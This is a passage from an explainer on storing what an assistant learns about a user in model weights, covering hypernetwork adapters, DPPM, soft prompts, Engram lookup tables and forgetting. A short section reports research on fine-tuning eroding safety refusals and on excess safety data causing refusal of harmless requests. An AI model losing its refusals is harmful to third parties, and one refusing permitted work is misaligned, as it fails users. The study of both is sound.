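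These figures come from 100 conversations of one exchange each, tested with two questions per conversation that were held back from training, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. Guessing would score 50%. More importantly, the questions were about whether a topic came up, so a model could answer them correctly without being able to use anything Ana said. The results were also sensitive to how the model was trained. With one pass through the training questions instead of ten, the model got only 46% of the "no" questions right, and with twenty passes it began to produce incoherent sentences. When a larger model wrote the questions, accuracy dropped to 55%.

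### An adapter in one pass

Both methods run a training job for every user, and would need another whenever the user said something new. A hypernetwork avoids this. It is a separate network that reads a text and directly outputs an adapter for the base model. The best-known recent example is Doc-to-LoRA (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026).

It builds on an older technique called context distillation, in which one model plays both teacher and student. The teacher has a text c in its context and answers a question x. The student gets the question without the text and trains to give the same answer. Formally, training looks for new weights θ_c that minimise

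KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ_c(y | x) )

averaged over many questions about the text. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. If training succeeds, the model behaves as though it had just read c. But someone has to generate the questions and run the gradient updates afresh for each text.

Charakorn and colleagues do the expensive part once. They keep the same objective but replace θ_c with θ + H_φ(c), where H_φ is the hypernetwork and φ its weights. Instead of fitting an adapter to one text, they train φ over a very large collection of texts and questions, until the adapters it outputs make the student match the teacher in general. After that, a new text needs no training at all:

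1. The frozen base model reads the text, and a program records its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token.
2. A fixed number r of learned query vectors draws on these activations by attention, the mechanism that lets a model weight some tokens more than others. However long the text is, the result is r vectors per layer.
3. The hypernetwork turns each vector into one row of A and one column of B, which gives an adapter of rank r.
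4. If the text is long, the program cuts it into K chunks, makes an adapter from each, and stacks them into one of rank r × K.

In one comparison on short passages, ordinary distillation with 100 generated questions took over ten minutes per passage and reached 65.0% of the score the base model got with the passage in its context. Doc-to-LoRA took less than a tenth of a second and reached 86.6%. A simplified version of Doc-to-LoRA, trained on passages of at most 256 tokens, could also recover a four-digit number hidden in a text of about 40,000 tokens, five times the base model's context window.

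A document is easier to deal with than a person, because it doesn't change its mind. Doc-to-LoRA reads each chunk independently, and stacking the adapters has the same effect as adding them up:

BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

A sum is the same in any order, so if one chunk contains Ana's message from March and another her message from September, nothing in the formula makes the later one count for more or links it to the message it amends. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that their hypernetwork has a built-in assumption that every question will be about the text it has just processed. This is reasonable for a document, but most of what Ana asks has nothing to do with her diet.

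### How DPPM handles order and age

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DPPM*, adapted Doc-to-LoRA to people in October. They found that using Doc-to-LoRA directly on conversation histories gave worse answers than giving the model no history. Their system, Dual-Path Parametric Memory, keeps the hypernetwork frozen and inserts a small trained module between the part that reads the text and the part that produces the adapter. At that point, each segment t of the history is a set of vectors. It is enough to follow one of them, q_t, which has 512 numbers.

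An obvious way to combine segments is to keep a running state and update it after each one, as a person might keep a single impression of a friend. The trouble is that each update overwrites a little of what was there. Suppose every session replaces a fifth of the state. Thirty sessions later, the contribution from March has shrunk to 0.8³⁰ of its original size, or about 0.1%. Chen and colleagues put this more generally. Take two histories that differ only in segment i, and let Δμ be the difference between the states they lead to. If every later update shrinks that difference to at most κ times its previous size, with κ below 1, then after T segments

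‖Δμ_T‖ ≤ κ^(T−i) ‖Δμ_i‖

The exponent is the segment's age, so early evidence fades exponentially, however important it was. This depends on the condition holding. If a system could learn to leave parts of its state untouched, the bound would not apply to those parts.

DPPM's Evidence path gets round the problem by going back to all the segments at once and taking a weighted average,

e = Σ w_t ⊙ q_t

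where ⊙ means multiplying number by number, and the weights w_t depend on what each segment contains. (The program also rescales the result, here and in the other path.) March reaches the average directly, without passing through thirty updates. Its share still gets smaller as the history grows, but no faster than September's does. The cost is that an average, like Doc-to-LoRA's sum, ignores order. Somebody who was vegetarian and took up fish would get the same e as somebody who ate fish and then became vegetarian.

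The Delta path supplies the order. It goes through the segments chronologically and keeps a state S, a small grid with 4 rows and 512 columns. For each segment it computes a key k_t, a list of four numbers that works roughly like an address, and then does three things:

- It reads what the state already holds at that address: q̂_t = S_(t−1)ᵀ k_t.
- It compares this prediction with the new segment and keeps part of the difference: d_t = β_t ⊙ (q_t − q̂_t). The gate β_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much.
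- It writes the result back: S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t d_tᵀ.

Keys have length 1, so reading the same address again returns q̂_t + d_t. A gate near 1 replaces the old content with the new segment, and a gate of 0.25 moves the content a quarter of the way towards the new segment. If September's message gets an address close to March's, the state already predicts most of the message, and the update mainly records the change. A good memory manager does something similar when it revises a text entry.

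An update at key k_t also shifts the result of reading at any other key k′, by (k_tᵀk′)d_t. The shift would be zero only if the two keys were at right angles, which they never are because every number in a DPPM key is positive. Each update therefore slightly disturbs everything else in the state, so facts about the same person interfere with each other.

Finally, the module mixes the outputs of the two paths in proportions learned in training, which are the same for every user. The frozen second half of the hypernetwork then turns the mixture into an adapter. In the accuracy tests, DPPM outperformed RPMem, an earlier system with only a running state, on models of 2 to 7 billion weights.

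Chen and colleagues also measured the fading. They placed one preference in a history, added up to 32 unrelated segments after it, and measured how strongly the combined vector still responded to a change in that preference. After 32 segments, RPMem kept 27% of its initial sensitivity in one version and 12% in another, while DPPM kept 97% and 67%. The test shows that old information still reaches the adapter, but not that the model uses it correctly. Sometimes old information should fade. For example, Ana's assistant should be less sensitive to the word "vegetarian" in October than it was in March.

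### Soft prompts

Some systems store what they learn about a user in a soft prompt, rather than in text or the model's weights. A language model converts each token of its context into a vector, and a soft prompt is a set of vectors that a program places there directly, ahead of the question. These vectors are produced by gradient updates and needn't correspond to any words. In the simplest form, each user gets a fixed set. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) makes the vectors depend on the question. Each user has a small table of trained vectors, about 65,000 numbers in total. A network shared by all users takes the question as input, selects what is relevant from the table and composes the soft prompt from it. To fill the table, the program goes through the user's history in chunks and adjusts the vectors so that the frozen model gets better at predicting the next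 chunk. The base model doesn't change, so removing the soft prompt restores its original behaviour exactly. Das and colleagues describe the table as interpretable, unlike a LoRA adapter or a fixed soft prompt, but it still consists of numbers, so Ana could not read it as she could a text entry.

### Voice, habit and tacit priorities

The arguments so far could treat weights as just a convenient, compact substitute for a long text. The more ambitious claim is that text cannot convey some of what matters about a person. Lin's examples are a particular way of writing, a company's brand style and a way of running a workflow. Biderman's are priorities and a sense of who should handle a problem. Das and colleagues argue that text suits exact facts but poorly captures how a person's preferences evolve.

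Some methods for training weights could not deliver this even in principle. Context distillation trains the student to match a teacher that has read the text, so the target leaves out anything in the text that the teacher misses. PLUM teaches only what the model's generated questions cover, and only in words. One PEFT Per User and DPPM are better candidates, because the first trains on what people did and the second trains its module on correct answers instead of a teacher's.

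The evidence from Das and colleagues on evolving preferences is mixed. As they predicted, the model in their main test answered more questions about changing preferences correctly with soft prompts (66.9%) than with retrieval (54.0%), but recalled facts better with retrieval (52.7% to 35.6%). However, the same model scored 73.4% on changing preferences when given the whole history in its context, which suggests that the text contained enough information but retrieval failed to fetch it.

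Text can also convey a user's voice if it includes examples. Three of Ana's emails are a good guide to her style, far better than a note that she writes "warmly but briefly". In Tan and colleagues' results, four past examples worked better than the adapter for imitating a user's headlines and tweets, although the adapter did better on titles of academic papers. None of these experiments tests whether a model can learn tacit priorities. Notion says that Engram's models approach the quality of the best general ones inside its product, but a partner's remark in a launch announcement is weak evidence.

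The case for learning in the weights is strongest for a user's habits. Predicting how many stars someone will give a product depends on how generously they usually rate, which shows only across hundreds of reviews. In one test, four retrieved reviews left the average error slightly higher than no personal data did, and a written profile raised it from 0.223 to 0.321. The adapter cut it to 0.179. Combining the adapter, the written profile and one retrieved review gave the lowest error, 0.143. The test had only about 110 questions, so the exact figures could easily shift.

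## The case for dividing the work

In the test on product ratings, combining an adapter, a written profile and a retrieved review gave the best predictions. This may only be because each kind of memory compensates for errors in the others. Some researchers go further and argue that facts about a person and the skill of using those facts are different things to learn, and should be stored in different places.

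### Fast and slow learning

The idea comes from complementary learning systems, a theory of human memory proposed by McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly in 1995. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* summarises the theory: the hippocampus quickly records each new episode in a code that keeps episodes apart, while the neocortex slowly extracts what many experiences have in common, in a code where memories overlap. The overlap lets the cortex generalise, but it also means that fast learning can disrupt existing memories. *A complementary systems account of word learning* explains that a network that learns by gradual weight changes needs many presentations of anything new, mixed in with old examples. Without the mixing, it suffers the interference that McCloskey and Cohen found. *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* gives the example that learning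 something about one's own dog shouldn't change one's beliefs about all dogs. In the theory, the hippocampus stores the new fact separately and replays it over time, often during sleep, so that the cortex can fit it in gradually. The actual division is less clear-cut, since people can also learn structure within minutes, and the hippocampus seems to help with that too. The theory can therefore suggest ways to design an assistant, but it isn't evidence that an assistant needs two memories.

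Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn the theory into a design for AI agents. The paper has 24 authors and appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Their design has three parts:

- The core model holds general knowledge and skills, and can work without long-term memory.
- Working memory holds what the model needs for the current exchange, such as the user's instructions and anything retrieved. It is small and temporary, much like the context.
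- Long-term memory keeps facts, events and personal experiences from one exchange to the next.

While someone is using the system, each message enters working memory, and the system determines whether to retrieve anything from long-term memory. After answering, it determines what to store. This learning happens in context, so Ana's message about fish can affect the next recipe she asks for. At rare intervals between uses, the system replays its stored memories and trains the core model on what it distils from them. It can then compress or discard some of the originals. Infrequent training gives the core model fewer chances to forget, and the stored memories supply old examples to mix with new ones.

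Dorovatas and colleagues want the core model to become more capable rather than memorise the store. Ana's diet would stay in long-term memory, while the core model might learn a more general lesson, for example that a new preference often amends an old one without cancelling it.

They also compare ways of storing memories. If each item has its own slot, a developer can add or delete one without disturbing the rest, but the store keeps growing and takes more computation to search. If items share a network's parameters, storage is compact and the model generalises better, but the items interfere with one another and it is hard to remove just one. Their scheme counts a set of trained vectors as slot-based memory if each item has its own vectors, so this distinction doesn't quite match the one between text and weights.

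They also warn about systems that freeze the core model and keep training a separate neural network as its memory. This protects the core model, but new memories can overwrite old ones in the separate network, which in their words "effectively shifts catastrophic forgetting to a different component of the system". The warning applies to any per-user adapter that a developer keeps training, as with Ana's in September, and to memories that keep a single running state, as the fading in RPMem showed. Text stores avoid this problem, but they must either grow without limit or compress their entries, which risks losing something important.

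The paper proposes a design and a research programme but leaves a problem unsolved for personal assistants, because millions of people share one core model. If a company consolidates Ana's memories into that model, the training affects everyone. If the company gives her private weights instead, they will probably take the form of an adapter, and Dorovatas and colleagues point out that low-rank updates can make forgetting worse and that merging adapters remains hard.

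### A lookup table inside the model

Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, draws the line differently. Each user's facts go into a few weights that belong to that user, and the skill of reasoning about facts goes into weights that everyone shares. Li, who works at the company Pine AI, relies on the Engram lookup table, which comes not from the start-up but from researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University. (Neuroscientists use the word "engram" for the physical trace of a memory.)

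Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, designed Engram to fix an inefficiency in ordinary language models. Recognising a name that spans several tokens takes a model several layers of computation, even though the name never changes and a table could supply the result. They therefore add a large table of trained numbers to a few of the model's layers. In the configuration that Li uses, each lookup works like this:

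1. At every position in the text, the program takes the last two tokens and the last three, after merging variants such as capital and small letters.
2. It hashes each sequence, which means applying a fixed arithmetic rule that turns the tokens into a row number. There are eight such rules for each of the two lengths, so the program gets 16 row numbers. Two different sequences can land on the same row, but using several rules limits the confusion.
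3. It joins the contents of those rows into one vector, e.
4. It computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the rows affect the model at this position.
5. It multiplies the rows' contribution by the gate and adds the result to the model's internal state.

The gate is

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

where h is the model's internal state, which reflects everything in the text so far, and d is the length of h. W_K is a trained matrix that converts the rows into a form comparable with h, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model then adds α · W_V e to its internal state, where W_V is another trained matrix. (The original design also applies a short smoothing step.) If the rows don't fit the context, the gate is close to zero and they have almost no effect.

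Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, measured such gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a large model released in September. For the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Setting all the tables to zero lowered the model's accuracy on a benchmark of questions about obscure subjects by 36.8 percentage points, more than two thirds of its original score. The model's answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. Much of this model's factual knowledge is therefore already separate from its ability to write a sentence.

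### Writing one user's facts into the table

Li's method uses the same table for facts about a user. Suppose Ana's assistant should complete the phrase "My diet is" with "vegetarian". The program calculates the row numbers from this phrase, which Li calls the trigger, by arithmetic alone, so it only has to find the values to store in those rows. The most accurate methods use the same gradient updates that train an adapter, with the trigger as the input and "vegetarian" as the desired output, but they change only about 16 rows. Training also opens the gate. In one of Li's models, the gate at the trigger rose from 0.02 to 0.99, while gates elsewhere stayed near zero. Because every other row keeps its old contents, writing a fact this way left the model's predictions on unrelated text almost unchanged in Li's tests.

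Rows that work well alone can interfere with each other when the table holds more than one fact about a user. With 100 facts, a one-step formula that needs no training made the right word the model's top choice only 6% of the time. Training each fact's rows separately raised this to 38%, and training all the user's rows together raised it to 68%. With all the rows trained together, the right word was among the model's top five choices 96% of the time.

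When Ana sends a message, the server copies her rows into the table, runs the model and then restores the original rows. The server swaps rows because "My diet is" leads to the same rows for everybody. Li also describes many users sharing one table at once without loss, but only if their trigger phrases differ. When Li added a second user whose facts used the same phrases as the first user's, recall for the first user fell from 64% to 8%.

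Li trains the remaining piece, the shared skill, into a single LoRA adapter, using examples from ten people who are not part of the test. Each example lists the relevant facts, asks a question that requires some inference from them, and gives the answer. The adapter can therefore learn how to reason from personal facts without learning anything about the users it will later serve.

In the main run, with 20 invented users, a model with both the rows and the shared adapter answered 44% of such indirect questions correctly, compared with 23% for the rows alone. A separate LoRA adapter for each user reached only 6%, although it recalled 99% of the facts when asked directly. Li attributes this to a per-user adapter having to learn the reasoning as well as the facts from a handful of examples.

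This is good evidence for sharing the skill, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the model, which had 1.22 billion weights and no training in following instructions. After Li trained it on questions and answers, the combined system's advantage over per-user adapters fell from about sevenfold to about threefold. On four ordinary instruction-tuned models, per-user adapters raised the average score on indirect questions instead of lowering it.

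### Addressable but not readable

People can read a text entry, and a program can find and change it without altering the others. A program can also find and change a single Engram row, but people can't read it. The debate over text and weights tends to treat these two properties as one.

| | Text entry | Per-user LoRA adapter | Engram rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where one fact is | In its own entry | Spread across the matrices A and B | In about 16 rows at known addresses |
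| When it can affect an answer | When it is in the context | Whenever the adapter is loaded | When the trigger phrase appears |
| Whether a person can read it | Yes | No | No |
| Which models can use it | Any language model | The base model it was trained on | The model it was written for, which must have an Engram table |

The rows are parametric memory, since they are weights produced by gradient updates. But if Ana's diet changes, a program can recompute the addresses and write new values there. In Dorovatas and colleagues' terms, the rows are closer to slots than to a shared network. They aren't entirely independent, though. When Li trained 1,000 facts together for one user, the right word came first only 35% of the time.

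Li calls the method a "glass box" because a developer can watch a gate open and measure what the rows add to the model's internal state. This mostly shows where and when a memory acts, and it is harder to tell what the memory contains. The rows' contribution points fairly clearly towards the stored word with the one-step formula, but much less clearly with the training methods that recall facts better. To show Ana what her rows contain, a company would probably keep a written list of triggers and answers alongside them, so it would also be maintaining a text memory.

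The lookup is also very literal. After Li stored a favourite spice under "My favorite spice is", the phrase "I love the spice" left the correct word around 1,400th in the model's ranking. Across four facts with five wordings each, storing a fact under one wording was enough for half of them. Storing it under all five fixed the rest, at five times the cost, but somebody has to think of the wordings in advance. (Retrieval also had trouble with rewording in Li's comparison.)

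The table also can't connect one fact to another. Li stored pairs such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked where the doctor works. The model was right 91% of the time when the question happened to end with the same words as the second fact's trigger, but only 13% of the time when it had to combine the facts. Ana's request for restaurants for her weekend in Porto would run into a similar problem, because it doesn't contain "My diet is" and so nothing in it leads to the rows about fish. The shared adapter may help with some questions of this kind, but Li still lists combining facts as an unsolved limitation. Ana's wish for short answers fits the table even less well, because it concerns the whole reply rather than the word that follows a phrase.

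Finally, the model has to learn to use the table during pretraining. When Li wrote the paper, no model with a trained Engram table was publicly available, so Li trained four small ones. In September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, which has such a table and 552 billion weights. Anyone can download and modify it under the MIT licence, so a developer could now try the method on a far larger model. Since V4.1-Flash also looks up sequences of four tokens, each trigger would lead to 24 rows per lookup layer instead of 16.

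The position of the table could matter more. Li's largest model has an early lookup layer and a late one. In a small test, the model correctly recalled every fact written into the late layer but only a quarter of those written into the early layer, because the layers above it changed the result. Chen and colleagues report in their study of the gates that V4.1-Flash has lookups in blocks 2 and 15, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another recent model with this kind of table, has one only in block 2. If Li's finding holds for larger models, the Qwen model would be a poor place to write facts about a user.

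### Distilling text memory into an adapter

A model without such a table can still divide the work between text and an adapter. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025), in *PRIME*, borrow the psychologists' distinction between episodic memory, for particular events, and semantic memory, for general knowledge and beliefs. They write the personalised model's answer to a question x as

M( x ; φ(x, H) ; θ ⊕ Δ_H )

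where H is the user's history, φ(x, H) is whatever retrieval finds in it for this question, θ is the base model's weights, and Δ_H is an adapter trained on the same history. The history appears twice. If someone changes H, retrieval can return the new version straight away, but Δ_H stays as it was until a developer trains it again.

*TSUBASA* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies this division to long conversations. The text side extracts facts and updates a store, as is usual. When a new entry conflicts with an old one, it combines the two into a dated account, whereas other memory managers would delete the old entry. Ana's entry would record that she was vegetarian but has eaten fish since 20 September 2026.

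The other side trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter for each user, in three steps:

1. The model reads each past session and writes questions and short answers about it.
2. A program removes poor examples, such as questions that contain their own answers, questions the conversation can't answer, and pairs whose answer differs too much from the teacher's.
3. The program trains the adapter on the remaining questions by context distillation, the technique that Doc-to-LoRA speeds up. Here the teacher has the full conversation history in its context.

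When the user later asks something, the model has both the adapter and a few retrieved notes.

Zhang and Wang tested a model with 14 billion weights on LoCoMo, scoring its answers by how far their words overlapped with the correct ones. The model scored 34.8 with notes alone, 14.7 with an adapter alone, and 37.6 with both. The adapter seems to help the model use the notes much more than it replaces them, roughly as expected if the notes supply facts and the adapter supplies skill. But with a model of 32 billion weights, adding the adapter to the notes raised the score only from 34.0 to 34.3. Zhang and Wang suspect that larger models already understand retrieved notes well enough. If so, this kind of adapter may have little to offer the much larger models behind the main consumer assistants.

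### When the user edits the text

Suppose Ana starts eating chicken in November. Instead of telling the assistant, she edits the entry on her memory page to "Eats fish and chicken." Retrieval can now find the corrected entry, but her adapter was trained on conversations from when she ate no meat. The model has one version of her diet in its context and possibly another in its weights, and it may not always follow the context.

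Training the adapter again might not help. In *TSUBASA*, the teacher reads the conversations, not the edited notes. Ana never mentioned chicken in a conversation, so a new adapter would learn the same outdated diet. If she had told the assistant about the change, the next round of training could have picked it up. A correction made only by editing the notes by hand doesn't reach the weights this way, though many people would expect it to be the most reliable kind.

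Text stores have a milder version of this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with persistent memory, notes that deleting the entry a user can see often leaves behind summaries and search data derived from it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a claim in a user's profile that stays active after the conversation supporting it is gone, and treats how to propagate such changes reliably as an open question. An adapter is also a derived copy, but a program can't search it for the word "vegetarian" the way it can search a summary.

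Some systems deliberately remove the text. In *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026), the program trains selected facts into the model, tests whether it can answer questions about them without retrieval, and deletes a fact from external memory if the model answers enough of the questions correctly. This keeps the store small, but Ana would have no entry to edit when a fact became outdated. *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access* (2026), which also moves selected memories into weights, concludes that training the model against stale memories is the wrong way to cancel them and that forgetting remains unsolved.

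One partial answer is to let memories in the weights expire. In *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026), a controller gives each fact a lifetime of between 25 and 20,000 days (almost 55 years) when it writes the fact into an adapter. The stored values decay over that time, and a second adapter learns to output "Unknown" when too little is left. This suits short-lived facts such as a hotel booking, but a diet would presumably get a long lifetime, so the old version could stay in the weights for years after Ana edits it.

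Rebuilding the adapter from the corrected text would be more direct. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) describes a pipeline that suits this well, although its purpose is different. The pipeline extracts short memories from conversations, writes twenty example conversations for each memory, and trains a LoRA adapter on them. Because every example comes from a particular memory, a developer could replace the twenty about Ana's old diet and train a new adapter on the updated set. Continuing to train the old adapter would be riskier, since some of what it learned from the discarded examples might remain.

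Rebuilding is getting faster. Training in *TSUBASA* takes one or two minutes for each of five passes through the data. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) uses a hypernetwork that processes a user's sessions in order and produces an adapter without any training for that user. Adding a session takes only one more step, because the hypernetwork carries forward a summary of all earlier sessions. Correcting an old session takes longer, because every later summary builds on it and has to be recomputed. This requires the developer to have kept the later sessions, and the result will be right only if those sessions don't repeat the old mistake.

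## Whether learning about one user damages other knowledge

People who prefer external memory often argue that storing what a model learns about a user in its weights can make it forget other things. This could affect other users, the model's general abilities or earlier facts about the same person. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others, and external memory also loses information, though in different ways.

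### Interference in a model with two weights

The damage is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Its weights are w = (1, 0), and its output for an input x = (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. User A's question is the input (1, 0), and the model gives the right answer, 1. User B's question is the input (0.6, 0.8), and the model gives 0.6 when the right answer is −1.

The error on B's question is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. If training minimises the squared error, a gradient update moves the weights along B's input, in proportion to that error:

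w ← w + η · (−1.6) · (0.6, 0.8)

B's input has length 1, so a step size of η = 1 corrects the answer completely. The weights become (0.04, −1.28), and B now gets 0.04 × 0.6 − 1.28 × 0.8 = −1. But A, asking the same question as before, gets 0.04 instead of 1. The change in A's answer is the error on B's question multiplied by the overlap between the two inputs:

−1.6 × (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) = −0.96

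If B's question had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and A's answer would not have changed. Smaller steps don't help, because each one still moves the weights along B's input and training ends at the same weights. In a real network, the gradients of the two outputs take the place of the two inputs, and the formula holds approximately for a small update.

The same model can give both answers correctly. Weights of (1, −2) give 1 for A and −1 for B, and training on both examples together would produce those weights. A's answer was lost because the training used only B's example, which is why developers often replay old examples alongside new ones.

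A keyed store has no overlap term. It keeps each user's entry under their own name, so storing B's entry doesn't change A's. Separate adapters also protect A. B's adapter is the change to the weights, (−0.96, −1.28), and the program adds it to (1, 0) only when B writes, so A still gets 1.

The risk to other users therefore comes from sharing weights, as Li found with the Engram lookup table. When the table held the rows of 100 users together, 46% of the checks for leaks between users returned another user's answer. When the server loaded only one user's rows at a time, 7 of 114 checks did, which Li attributes to coincidences such as two people having the same favourite spice.

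However, giving every user a separate adapter does not protect B from the other two kinds of damage. If (1, 0) is a question about tax law that anyone might ask, B gets 0.04 with the new adapter loaded. The same happens if (1, 0) is something B taught the assistant in March.

### General knowledge

Li also tested how much a personal adapter affects a model's predictions on text unrelated to its user. For each of 20 invented users, Li trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on a model with 1.22 billion weights, then measured the model's loss on about 262,000 tokens of unrelated text. The loss was measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Without an adapter, the loss was about 0.73. The adapters raised it by 1.784 on average, so the model typically gave each byte less than a third of its former probability. The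 increase ranged from 0.44 to 3.74 across users. Writing the same users' facts into rows of the lookup table raised the loss by 0.00005.

The difference is roughly what the two-weight model predicts, because a loaded adapter affects every token, while table rows act only at their trigger phrases. In another of Li's tests, an adapter trained on one fact about a user shifted the model's internal state even on the phrase "The capital of France is".

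These figures come from Li's small base model. Per-user adapters did better on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion weights. On indirect questions about the user, they raised average accuracy by 9 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, and 0% to 20% of users got worse results than with the untouched model. On the small model, accuracy fell by 13 points and 85% of users got worse results.

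Li's explanation is that a strong model's own reasoning hides the damage, but there may also have been less damage to hide. Li did not report the loss on unrelated text for these four models, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right. The test questions were also about the user, and a model could get better at those while getting worse at an unrelated subject such as tax law.

A study of translation gives some reason to expect less damage in larger models. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned models on some languages and tested them on others. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones from the same family. With 117,000 sentence pairs, there was little forgetting in most cases. With 54 million, there was much more, and the models built only for translation almost stopped working on some language pairs.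 To check that the amount of data was responsible, Liu and Niehues took larger and larger samples from the same source, and forgetting grew with each one.

By this standard, training on Ana's messages looks fairly safe, because three messages are very little data for a large model, even after a program has expanded them into a few hundred examples. But Li's invented users had only 34 facts each, and the adapters trained on those facts did a great deal of damage to the small model. The number of facts is evidently not enough to predict the damage, since a developer can repeat a few examples many times.

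Using LoRA may not provide much protection either. Liu and Niehues cite a 2024 result by Biderman and colleagues that LoRA "learns less and forgets less" than training all the weights, but LoRA had no clear advantage in Liu and Niehues's own experiments. The form of the instructions mattered more. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights and tested it on translation from English to Indonesian, which was not in the training data. When the training used ordinary written instructions, the model's translation quality score rose from 71.6 to 80.9. When special language markers replaced the instructions, the score barely changed, at 72.1. So training on one thing can also improve another. This can happen in the two-weight model too, if the correction B needs also suits A.

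### A small change at every update

Damage that is tolerable after one round of training may become serious after a hundred. In October, Wu (2026) examined this in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* by using three methods to train a 48-layer model on seven tasks, one after another. The first method changed only the model's built-in lookup table, which is the same general kind of table as Engram. The second trained a new LoRA adapter for each task and merged it into the model before the next task. The third kept training a single adapter throughout.

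After the seven tasks, Wu gave the model general maths and code problems and measured how far its internal state had moved from the original model's, as a percentage of the original state's size.

| What the training changed | Drift on general maths | Drift on general code |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table only | 26% | 15% |
| A new adapter for each task, merged into the model | 64% | 35% |
| One adapter, trained throughout | 97% | 39% |

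The drift from the lookup table reached 25% after the first task and then stayed at about that level, while both kinds of LoRA kept drifting. Successive changes to the table largely cancelled out. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the changes made in each round, the squared size of the total change is

‖v₁ + v₂ + …‖² = Σ ‖v_j‖² + 2 Σ (v_a · v_b)

where the last sum covers every pair of rounds. If each round moved the state in an unrelated direction, that sum would be zero. For the table it was strongly negative, and the squared total drift came to only 15% of the sum of the rounds' squared changes. For the two LoRA methods it was between 40% and 56%.

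A drift of 26% sounds like a lot, and Li found almost no change from writing to a table. The likely reason for the difference is that Li wrote a few dozen short facts, whereas Wu trained whole tasks, whose two- and three-word sequences also turn up in ordinary maths problems. In any case, Wu's model solved every general code problem that it had solved before. Its internal state can move a long way without changing an answer. Suppose the model prefers the token y to a rival c by a margin m. If training moves the final internal state by e and leaves the output layer alone, the new margin is

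m′ = m + (u_y − u_c) · e

where u_y and u_c are the output layer's weights for the two tokens. Only movement along u_y − u_c counts, and c overtakes y only once that movement has used up the whole margin. This is one reason to be careful with Li's test as well: a higher loss on unrelated text means worse predictions, but not necessarily a wrong answer to a question about tax law.

Wu concludes that a model that must keep learning indefinitely should write new knowledge only into the table. The argument is persuasive for a shared model, because damage accumulates and affects all its users. It is weaker for per-user adapters, because Ana's assistant can unload her adapter at any time to get the base model back, and a developer can retrain the adapter from scratch instead of adding to it for years.

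The design that Li recommends still does some damage to general knowledge. Its shared reasoning adapter raised the loss on unrelated text by 0.386 bits per byte, about a fifth of the damage done by a personal adapter. A developer has only one shared adapter to test, but the damage affects every user, including those who have told the assistant nothing.

### Safety training

Models also learn in training to refuse dangerous requests, so later training can weaken those refusals. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) treats this weakening as catastrophic forgetting and cites Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that it can happen even when the new training data is harmless.

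In their own experiments, they tested whether adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data makes replies less harmful. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it 700 harmful prompts. A scoring model rated the replies from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The average score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 randomly chosen safety examples, and 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly across different kinds of harm. These scores were all taken after fine-tuning, so they measure how much the added examples helped, but not how much safety the ordinary training had removed.

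A company that trained an adapter for each user could mix such examples into everyone's training data. They would make up less than 1% of the data in this experiment, but probably a much larger share of Ana's. Pham and colleagues also found that too many of these examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. One of their test questions is how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a program.

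The company would also have to test every adapter, since each one could weaken refusals differently. Keeping adapters separate doesn't confine this damage to their owners, because if someone's adapter makes the assistant willing to explain how to hurt people, the victims will probably be people who never use it. External memory has an advantage here because it leaves the weights that produce refusals unchanged, although text in the context can still influence what the model agrees to do.

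### One person's facts against each other

Learning about a user can also make a model lose earlier facts about the same person. In one of Li's tests, an adapter trained on 100 facts about one user ranked the right word first for all of them. With 1,000 facts, the adapter did so for only 38%, and the lookup table for 35%, even though the table had done so well on unrelated text.

The table had enough room for all 1,000 facts. When Li gave each fact its own rows and tested the facts one at a time, recall stayed at 98% or above. The interference appeared only when all the facts were active together.

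Ana's case is easier than this test because it would take her a long time to tell her assistant 1,000 things. But it is also harder, because her facts arrive over months, whereas Li trained all of a user's facts together. If a developer keeps training her adapter on the newest facts, the old examples are no longer in the training data to stop their answers from changing, just as A's example was missing when the two-weight model learned from B.

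Wu's experiment comes closer to this, although its models learned tasks rather than facts about a person. After the seven tasks, the model with the lookup table had lost as much of what it learned from earlier tasks as the model with a single adapter. It had also initially learned the difficult tasks less well, perhaps because its table feeds into an early layer, where writing facts worked badly for Li. Merging a new adapter after each task preserved the earlier tasks best, even though it disturbed the model's general state far more than changing the table did.

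A method can protect the base model well but protect earlier lessons badly, or the reverse. Wu measured how far the model's state drifted on each old task's questions and found that this predicted well how much the model forgot that task, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Forgetting did not track drift on general maths and code problems.

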